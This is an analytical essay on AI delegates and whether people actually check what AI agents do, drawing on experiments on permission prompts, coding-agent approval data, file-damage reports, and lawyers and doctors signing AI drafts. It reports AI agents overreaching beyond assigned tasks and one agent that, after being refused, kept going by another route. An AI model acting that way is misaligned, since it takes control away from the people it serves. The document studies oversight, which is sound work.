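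Some evidence suggests that AI delegates could represent people in more detail than parties do. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from the 2022 presidential election in Brazil, where volunteers had chosen between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Language models trained on some of these choices tended to predict the others better than a rule that assumed each volunteer always sided with the candidate closest to their politics. That rule is fairly easy to beat, but it roughly matches the choice a party system offers.

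Fulay and colleagues also suggest that a representative could eventually vote as the investor would after studying the proposal properly. This would make human review much harder, because Maria can check a vote only against her current view, not the view she would have after a week of reading. Any objection she raised could always be dismissed on the grounds that she hadn't done the reading.

### The case against

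Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help citizens deliberate, for example by translating or summarising, but should not speak or decide for them. They think much of the value of deliberation comes from taking part, because people learn what others need, have to justify themselves, and sometimes change their minds. Someone who sends a delegate misses most of this. They also worry that people who hand over their opinions will become worse at forming them.

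The evidence for this is mixed. In the budget study, people changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part in the discussion and 13.9 points after being represented, so those who were represented reconsidered almost as much. Enríquez and colleagues also cite experiments in which groups did worse when members could delegate their votes than when everyone voted or the uninterested abstained. But this was partly because people couldn't tell who would make a good delegate, and an agent trained to copy one's own views raises different problems.

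Another objection is that accountability requires a human who can answer questions. Jarrett and colleagues say they built their representatives for simulation and don't advocate them as a substitute for human accountability. If a board member votes to close an office, the staff can ask her why, and the shareholders can replace her. If her delegate votes instead, she may never have considered the question, and any reasons the delegate gives afterwards may not be what determined its vote. This argument against delegates is strong for legislators and directors but weaker for ordinary voters, who don't owe anyone an explanation even when they vote themselves.

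Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that an AI system's summary of what a group wants should not bind anyone. In their view, a group has no single will that a good enough instrument could measure, because what people appear to want depends on how they are asked and how their answers are combined. Such summaries should therefore help a group work out what to do but leave the decision to the group.

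Habermolt's tests support the point that the result depends on how answers are combined. Its builders compared ten ways of turning the same opinions into one statement. The platform's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents' opinions, but they were too vague for a policymaker to use. A single model told to be specific wrote much more usable statements, but they represented the opinions less well. The result of an ordinary election also depends on the voting rule, but people know that rule before they vote.

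Buterin doesn't want AI to replace human judgment. He called "AI becomes the government" dystopian, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, from the rival project BeTrueCore, goes further. It accepts his diagnosis but would return the vote to the human and protect it with cryptography. That would help people who are afraid to vote honestly, but not people who have no time to vote.

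The case for AI delegates seems strongest in shareholder votes, where a fund manager who knows little about what the investor wants would usually vote instead. It is weakest in a citizens' assembly or a team meeting, where people would otherwise take part and learn from one another.

### Correcting a vote that has taken effect

Habermolt can accept late corrections because nothing depends on its results. Suppose Maria belongs to a housing cooperative that votes by 51 to 49 to pay a contractor $200,000 for a new roof. Her delegate voted yes, but she would have voted no, and the tie would have defeated the motion. She learns how it voted from a weekly email three days after the cooperative paid. She can correct her delegate's memory for the next vote, and the cooperative could recompute the result, but the contractor has the money and may already have ordered the tiles. To undo the decision,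 she would have to propose a new motion and persuade people to break a contract.

Letting people correct their votes afterward may not fix the result, even if nobody has acted on it yet. Suppose 1,000 AI delegates pass a motion by 540 votes to 460, and 60 of the yes votes misrepresent people who would have voted no. If all 60 people corrected their votes, the motion would fail by 480 to 520. But if only 9% did, about the share of Habermolt users who had ever revised an opinion, it would still pass by 535 to 465. The voting rule also affects how much damage such errors do. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), which considers AI representatives for people who would otherwise abstain, reports that majority voting can be much more vulnerable to such errors than the fairer methods it examines.

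For binding votes, then, the useful time for review is before the poll closes. The delegate could send Maria its intended vote and main reason a few days early, and abstain on large or irreversible decisions unless she confirms. Some people will miss the message, and their abstentions will lower turnout, which delegates were meant to raise. But an abstention doesn't count as support for something they oppose. A cooperative could also wait a week between the count and the payment so that members can report mistaken votes.

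A waiting period is harder to combine with a secret ballot. Correcting Maria's vote after the count requires knowing which vote was hers. If nobody knows, she can still show that her delegate misunderstood her, but the cooperative can't remove that vote from the total.

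## What people approve when AI agents ask for permission

Sending Maria her delegate's intended vote before the poll closes protects her only if she rejects the votes she disagrees with. The best evidence on whether people do this comes from an experiment about errands, though some involved speaking for someone.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied **overreach**, meaning actions that go beyond what the principal asked for. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated AI assistant through one day. The assistant tidied the person's inbox in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their travel plans in the evening. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other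 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model screened the actions beforehand, letting eight through and referring ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these classes and ran automatically.

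The third group was the worst protected, even though its members had thought about what they wanted before the assistant asked for anything.

| Design | Prompts per person | Time spent, including writing rules | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model screens, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

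Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group, so the first two groups blocked more overreach without simply refusing more of everything. The gap between the first and third groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the second and third was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

In the second group, the model made no errors, but people approved 46% of the overreach it referred to them. A program that refused everything the model referred would have blocked all seven cases of overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

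### Rules that left the decision for later

The 35 people in the third group wrote 140 rules, 114 of which were "ask". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four classes. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the action comes up, so most of the group again had to judge actions one at a time.

Together they faced 245 cases of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31, and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered a permission prompt, and people approved 133 of them. So a person had explicitly approved about 90% of the overreach that went ahead in this group.

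"Ask" is a reasonable choice for someone who can't foresee what will come up. A "never" rule on spending would have stopped the airport ride. But in the private information class, every action was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing appropriate, and only 10 of the 35 chose it. Before the task, Yan also asked everyone how an assistant should treat some examples. People later saw 56 prompts for things they had said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the details, and others may not have been paying attention.

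The third group approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the first group, and this difference is harder to explain. Anyone with a "never" rule saw no prompt, so the people who did see one may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't fully explain the difference, because the group would still have approved 54% if everyone with an "allow" or "never" rule had seen the prompt and refused. The third group don't seem to have rushed, either. They took about nine seconds per prompt, compared with about eight in the first group, although the first group's prompts included some trivial ones. Yan didn't ask people for their reasons.

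These results support the "never" rule suggested earlier for Maria's delegate, which stops it from explaining why anyone is away. That rule requires no further decision from her, while an "ask" rule for delivery dates protects her only as well as she judges each prompt when it appears. Yan suggests that a settings page show people examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce before they choose it.

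Even a "never" rule works only if software recognises the actions it covers. Yan sorted the experiment's actions into classes by hand, but when a language model sorted real software tools, simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped.

### Phone calls and public posts

The share of people who approved each kind of overreach varied a great deal.

| Overreach | Approves every action | Model screens | Own rules |
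|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |

The first two are acts of speech, and their approval rates are at opposite ends of the range in the first two groups. People were fairly careful about a post that anyone could read, perhaps because it reveals that a home is empty. Almost everyone approved the phone call, which sounds like ordinary help.

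But someone who approves a call has not approved what the assistant will say in it. A prompt can show the full text of a post, but a phone call has no text to review in advance. The airline might ask for a passport number or offer an earlier flight. Approving a call is therefore closer to authorizing the assistant to speak for you than to checking a statement, and a one-line prompt can specify little about what the assistant may say or agree to.

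Whether these approvals were mistakes is debatable. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the person would have liked it. Someone who is glad to have the flight confirmed and presses "allow" has authorised the call. So 59.6% isn't quite a detection rate, because some of the overreach people approved was welcome. This matters less for comparing the three designs, since all three groups faced the same seven actions.

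The experiment has other limits. It lasted about 11 minutes, nobody's money or privacy was at stake, and a person who would refuse a real $12 charge may not bother to refuse an imaginary one. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone to fill it, so only 16 of its 35 members came from the random assignment. With only those 16 counted, the gap between the rules group and the first group was slightly larger, at 25 percentage points, so the later recruits didn't create it.

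People in all three groups said they felt in control, including those who had approved the most overreach. A company that judged its approval settings by asking users how they felt would have seen no difference among the groups.

### What Claude Code users approve

Most of the evidence from real use comes from programmers. By default, Claude Code asked before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks a rate this high means many users are clicking by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes.

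The contrast shows that users are willing to say no, but it is weaker evidence that they neglect the individual prompts. Plans are debatable, and a user may reject one just to ask for changes. Once a user has accepted a plan, most of the commands that carry it out should be acceptable too.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that no longer trigger a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Yan's participants, by contrast, mostly avoided committing to a rule.

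Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

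This is plausible, but a rise in interruptions may not mean that users catch more mistakes, because someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. In Anthropic's breakdown, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start.

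Approval rates for finished code also rise with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code changes submitted by AI agents and found that their approval rate for GitHub's Copilot rose by 9.1 percentage points. Among people who reviewed changes from several agents, the rise was similar for each one, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This suggests that the reviewers had changed, rather than the code, unless all the agents improved by about the same amount.

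### Reports of damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public complaints about AI agents misusing people's files between February 2024 and March 2026, which show what can happen when approval fails. The title refers to "YOLO mode" (from "you only live once"), a nickname for settings that let an agent act without asking.

User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched the prompts off or otherwise approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide well. A few reports involved both. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever that file contains. A delegate's request to "reply to the supplier" would have the same fault if it didn't show Maria the reply.

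So in most of the 105, the problem was that nobody was reading prompts, not that someone misjudged one. Zhong and colleagues argue that people stop reading them because a single session can produce hundreds.

The 36% figure does not measure how often review fails. Users who refuse a destructive command usually have nothing to report, so a collection of complaints contains the failures of review and hardly any of its successes. The 290 reports also include 83 about weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone. Review was seldom the only problem. The model's errors contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software that runs the agent contributed to 218.

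### What programmers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike. Another said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they were "not going to read anything".

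Most people said they check some requests more carefully than others. About 77% said they do this for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% for requests they didn't expect. If they do as they say, they follow something like the rule that review is worth the effort when harm or error is likely. They might then approve 95% of prompts and still read the ones that matter.

People tend to overrate their own diligence, though, so Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably higher than a third. They recruited participants through professional contacts and online forums, which probably attracted people with strong views about permissions.

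Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect tiredness or a deadline. This is a problem for software that learns what to allow from a user's past approvals. A system that learned directly from the 133 approvals in Yan's experiment would have learned to overreach. Yan is more optimistic and suggests that after repeated approvals of messages to one person, the software could propose an "allow" rule for that person, which the user would have to confirm. Confirmation helps only if the user thinks harder about the rule than about the prompts.

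After one interviewee refused several requests from an agent, it stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. A delegate could similarly try different wording after a refusal. If Maria refuses to let it accept 14 March, it might tell the meeting that "mid-March should work". She would need to be able to refuse the commitment itself as well as a particular wording of it.

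### Why an approval rate can't show whether people check

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 930 are sound and 70 are wrong. Four very different reviewers could each approve 93% of the 1,000.

| Reviewer | Sound requests approved | Wrong requests approved | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 930 of 930 | 0 of 70 | 93% | 100% |
| Catches half | 895 of 930 | 35 of 70 | 93% | 50% |
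| Refuses 7% at random | 865 of 930 | 65 of 70 | 93% | 7% |
| Refuses only sound requests | 860 of 930 | 70 of 70 | 93% | 0% |

If p is the share of requests that are wrong, d the detection rate, and f the share of sound requests that the reviewer refuses, then

**approval rate = (1 − p) × (1 − f) + p × (1 − d)**

Anthropic's 93% is the left side of the equation, and each of the three numbers on the right side could take many values. To find d, someone has to know which requests were wrong.

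Yan's first group shows how much the approval rate depends on p. Seven in every 18 prompts they saw were overreach, and they approved about 73% of all prompts. If only 2% had been overreach and they had judged prompts in the same way, they would have approved 93% without being any less careful.

Anthropic also ran a test in which a research company hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

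This is much stronger evidence of poor checking than the 97% approval rate, but the detection rate for working programmers may be higher, because the testers had no code of their own to protect. Anthropic also had an interest in a low human score, since it published the result while announcing that the automated check would become the default. And it doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands. A tester who refused 13.6% of all commands at random would have had the same score without noticing any danger.

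Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics used in psychology, combines the two rates. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-written work. In the notation used here,

**d′ = Φ⁻¹(d) − Φ⁻¹(f)**

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer refuses wrong and sound requests equally often, and a higher value means that they can better tell the two apart. A second measure, the criterion, is minus half the sum of the same two terms. It shows how far the reviewer leans towards approving, whatever the request.

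In an experiment on approval prompts by Hossain and colleagues, people shown the ordinary prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests and 8% of legitimate ones. With a prompt that explained the combined effect of several steps, they refused 76% and 14%. d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, and the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.19. These values are rough because they pool everyone's answers, but they suggest that the fuller prompt made people both better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones and more inclined to refuse in general. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers often miss changes in the criterion because they report only people's accuracy and how often they agree with the AI.

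Favouring approval can be sensible. If only 2% of requests are wrong, and refusing a sound request does as much harm as approving a wrong one, a reviewer should refuse only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to come from a wrong request as from a sound one. But if approving a wrong request does 49 times as much harm as refusing a sound one, the reviewer should refuse whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong request than from a sound one. So whether an approval rate is too high depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

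### From commands to sentences

Mistakes usually do less harm in coding. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that agents built on Claude took for other companies, and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, giving the example of sending an email to a customer. So almost all the approval data from coding concern actions that can be undone, unlike a delegate's speech. A programmer with backups and tests can reasonably approve a command after a glance, but might read an email to a customer twice. Maria could therefore be more careful than the 93% figure suggests.

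She can also read a sentence more easily than a shell command, and she knows her own opinions better than a programmer knows an unfamiliar program. Her delegate might need her approval five times in a meeting rather than hundreds of times a day.

But Maria can't leave the details to an agent as safely as programmers can. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. This works well when only the result matters. When a delegate speaks for someone, deciding how to do it means choosing the words, and those words may determine what the person has committed to. If Maria checks only that her delegate plans to support a March release, it may leave out her condition about the login page.

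The most direct evidence on AI that speaks for people is less encouraging. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write an everyday message or post, such as a reply to their mother, who had asked about work. Each person then read an AI agent's draft, which included something it shouldn't have, such as their company's confidential plans. Nearly half (48%) preferred the agent's draft or thought the two were equally good.

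The researchers then pointed out the sensitive details and asked how harmful it would be to share them. The participants' own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the details they later judged harmful to share. If they had sent the drafts they preferred, they would have disclosed 38.4%, or 55.0% if everyone who liked both had sent the agent's. Only 28% chose their own, safer draft and mentioned privacy as a reason. Many of the others were thinking about tone or catchy wording.

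Today's models would probably leak less than these did, and the researchers deliberately picked drafts that leaked. The facts were also invented, and participants might have guarded their own secrets better. But the messages were short and in plain English, and each person reviewed only one, so neither technical language nor a long queue of prompts can explain what they missed. Nobody had told them to look for private information, just as nobody will tell Maria what is wrong with a draft before she reads it.

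## Professionals who sign what a machine has drafted

Doctors, lawyers and insurers' medical reviewers send what they approve under their own names, unlike the volunteers who preferred an AI agent's indiscreet drafts but were never going to send them. These professionals also have the training to notice mistakes, and many have a legal duty to look for them. One would expect them to check more carefully than people clicking through permission prompts.

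### Doctors who answer patients

Many clinics let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now use a language model to draft the replies. The doctor can send the draft, edit it, or write a different reply. The model is the simplest kind of delegate, and its principal, the doctor, is also the reviewer.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, published between 2023 and 2025. Most used simulated or anonymised messages, but some followed clinicians in ordinary practice, often using GPT-4 in the Epic medical records system. In these live pilots, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use.

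Programmers, by contrast, accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests. Part of the reason may be that a programmer who refuses a command holds up the work, whereas a doctor who ignores a draft just types a reply, as they would have done without it. People may readily reject a machine's output when doing so causes them little trouble.

The editing is harder to interpret. Researchers often measure it by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the message the doctor sent. Deleting "not" from "do not stop taking the tablets" reverses the advice with a distance of only four characters, counting the space, while a friendlier greeting might have a distance of thirty. Frequent editing shows that doctors read at least the parts they changed, but not how many wrong drafts reached patients.

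Editing also takes up time that the drafts were meant to save. Researchers at New York University found that clinicians replied about 20 seconds faster with a draft, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. These figures imply that a reply normally takes a little under five minutes. At 20 seconds per reply, a doctor who answered 30 messages a day would save ten minutes. TechTarget adds that reviewing and editing could cancel out the gain. *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing* reports that a larger analysis, led by Dartmouth, of more than 146,000 primary care conversations found that drafts don't consistently reduce the workload and may sometimes add to it.

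Many clinicians in the live pilots still felt that the drafts had made their work easier. They may be right, since correcting a text can be less tiring than starting one. But if Maria feels that her delegate saves her time, that is weak evidence that it does.

Doctors can't pick out the bad drafts by how they sound. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small study by Kaur and colleagues, in which 49 health professionals rated ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by real doctors. They gave the model's replies higher marks for empathy and readability, with no significant difference in accuracy or relevance. They recognised the model's replies 73% of the time and the doctors' replies only half the time. GPT-3.5 is several years old, and current models write better. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," said Sarah Preum, one of the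 Dartmouth researchers. Maria would have the same problem with a delegate that has learned her style.

Sometimes the model is wrong about who will read the reply. In another study in the same review, Tse and colleagues had GPT-4 draft replies to messages from patients aged 12 to 17 and from the adults who can write on their behalf. The model correctly identified the adult only 76% of the time, though it revealed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1% of cases. A doctor who checks only the medical advice could still approve a reply that addresses a 15-year-old when her mother wrote the message. Maria would likewise have to check who will hear a remark about Ben before approving it, since it may be fine for her manager but wrong for a supplier.

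### Lawyers and invented cases

A lawyer's signature on a court filing is an approval step with legal force. Under Rule 11 of the Delaware Court of Chancery, for example, anyone who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments. So lawyers already had a duty to check drafts when they began using AI to write them.

Two New York lawyers cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up in a claim against the airline Avianca. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, lists this among the earliest examples.

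Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

With a few exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out inventions that nobody noticed and AI-assisted filings that were accurate, so the total can't show how often lawyers fail to check. Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database, told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

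The number of recorded cases is also falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in little more than half of the fourth. Courts can take months to rule, so these figures partly reflect earlier filings. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. If he is right, fewer invented cases reach the courts because fewer appear in the drafts, and lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before (in the notation used earlier, p has fallen but d may not have changed).

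### What a Delaware court said about delegated checking

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, shows how a false statement can survive several people's review. On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief with invented citations and quotations. The other side pointed them out five days later. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had used AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations. They attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review.

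They also filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. For instance, it still cited one decision for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a personal financial interest aligned with the company's. That decision is about using company money for personal benefit and does not contain this idea.

The judge's order of 1 July in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) treats the signature as a certification to the court that carries a duty the signer can't delegate. Lawyers can't meet that duty by relying on a paralegal, the judge wrote, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She ordered the signer and his firm to explain why she should not sanction them. The court later fined him $2,500 but didn't penalise the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards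 Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026).

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of the tool he used, so he had good reason to know the risks. He had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, which means three people could have opened the cited decisions before the brief went to court.

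Lack of time doesn't remove the duty to check a draft before signing it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware federal case in which three lawyers, including one who had received the brief at the last minute, filed it with invented authorities. The judge found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct. The lawyer who had received the brief late accepted responsibility, and the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. The late delivery seems to have reduced his punishment.

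False citations often harm other people more than the lawyer who filed them. The opponent has to spend hours looking for decisions that don't exist, and the client may lose the case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of one lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Most of the fines mentioned here are smaller. In a Kansas patent case, the fine was $12,000, and the judge wrote that a reasonably competent lawyer should know the obligations that come with "signing a court filing without checking it for accuracy", according to ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with 12000 fine for AI generated submissions*.

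A reviewer who has missed something also has a motive to misdescribe the review. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed a document with fabricated quotations. When the court asked about it, he said he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention that the errors came from an AI tool. The Justice Department's own investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty to be honest with the court. If Maria's chief of staff approved a bad statement on her behalf, his account of how carefully he read it might not be reliable.

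### The errors that a search won't find

Anyone can find out in seconds whether a case exists. CourtListener, a free service run by the Free Law Project, where Hicks works, checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million. But a search can't show whether a real case supports the argument. In tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Hicks sorts the errors by what it takes to catch them, and a delegate speaking for Maria might make a rough equivalent of each.

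| Error in a brief | What catches it | Equivalent for Maria's delegate |
|---|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | A search | It quotes an email she never wrote |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | Reading the case | It cites her email about March but drops her condition |
| A case that a court has overturned | A citator, which tracks later rulings | It repeats a view she has since given up |
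| A needless concession or a dropped argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | It accepts March and never mentions the login fault |

Lawyers have better tools for checking drafts than most principals will. A company could build a search that checks whether Maria wrote a particular email, but there is no equivalent of a legal citator for checking a person's opinions. As models improve, fabrications that a search can catch will probably become rarer, and catching a larger share of the remaining errors will require a reviewer who knows Maria's position.

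The legal cases suggest that neither a duty to check nor the threat of punishment is enough to make people check. The lawyers in *Leiske* faced both, but their opponents found the errors first. Those opponents had access to the same decisions and a strong reason to look for mistakes, and Maria's colleagues will seldom have either.

### Cigna's batches of denials

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, signed claim denials in batches. The system that flagged the claims, called PXDX (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is older and much simpler than today's language models. It compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepts for it, and marks the claim for denial if they don't match. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so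 the denials went to Cigna's medical directors to sign.

Internal records showed that these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said that the doctors didn't see the patients' records, and one recalled, "We literally click and submit." Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

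If the former employees are right, even skilled doctors would have caught almost no mistakes, because nothing in front of them could have revealed one. The list was in effect a standing rule to deny certain claims, and the signatures made the denials look individually approved. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, largely agreed with this description. He said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PXDX denials, but defended the practice because it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Checking each one by hand, he said, would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors.

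Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether the patient receives care. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures.

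One of the denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose physician had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, in a letter signed by one of its medical directors. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

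ProPublica does not report how many of the other denials were wrong, and one successful appeal is not enough to estimate the number. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, which would leave 285,000 of the 300,000 denials without a second look.

Quick approval also increased the number of denials. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay a small claim than to examine it. For example, it had paid every claim for a certain nerve test. Cigna expected that adding the test to the PXDX list would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Similarly, if Maria can approve a message with one click, her delegate may send many messages that she would never have thought worth writing.

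### The lawsuit since 2023

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, accusing it of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PXDX is an "algorithm". Cigna also notes there that the judge had dismissed one federal claim by all the plaintiffs and two further claims by three of them.

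Those three lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. This points to a difficulty for anyone who receives a signed decision. A patient can't tell from a doctor's signature whether the doctor read the file or approved fifty denials at once. Similarly, a listener who hears that Maria "approved" a statement can't tell how carefully she reviewed it.

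By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were coordinating witness interviews with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and the court had earlier scheduled the trial for November 2027. It was still undecided whether a signature after 1.2 seconds counts as review.

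### How the three professions compare

| | Doctors' replies | Court filings | Cigna's denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of an error | The patient | The client and the opponent, and the lawyer if someone notices | The patient |
| Whether the reviewer can see it | Often only by opening the medical record | Yes for an invented case, with a search; other errors take careful reading | No, according to former employees |
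| Time for each item | Just under five minutes at New York University | Whatever the deadline leaves | 1.2 seconds |
| Who checks the reviewer | The patient, who may not know enough to object | The opponent and the judge | An outside reviewer, if the patient keeps appealing |

These sources can't show which profession misses the most errors, because each measures something different. The hospital pilots recorded how often clinicians used and edited drafts, Charlotin counts failures a court noticed, and the Cigna records show review speed. But the conditions differ enough to suggest which kind of delegate each case is relevant to.

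When Maria approves her own delegate's emails, she is in much the same position as the doctors. She can easily discard a draft, and she has time to read it. She is also better placed to review than they are, because she knows her own views without looking anything up and a bad message harms her as well as the recipient. If doctors who read their drafts spend most of the time saved on editing, she should expect her delegate to save her less time than its makers promise.

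The legal cases are more relevant to formal acts, such as a contract or a board member's vote, where the signature commits someone and the other side may be looking for mistakes. Even in the legal cases, the lawyer is usually speaking for a client who has never read the brief, so the client depends on the lawyer's check, as Maria would depend on her chief of staff's if he approved statements for her.

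The Cigna case is a warning mainly for companies that approve statements in bulk. Suppose a company gives 50 managers a delegate each, every delegate sends 40 messages a day, and one employee has to approve them all. In an eight-hour day she would have about 14 seconds for each message, and she wouldn't know most of the managers' views on the subject.

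## Why reviewers stop checking

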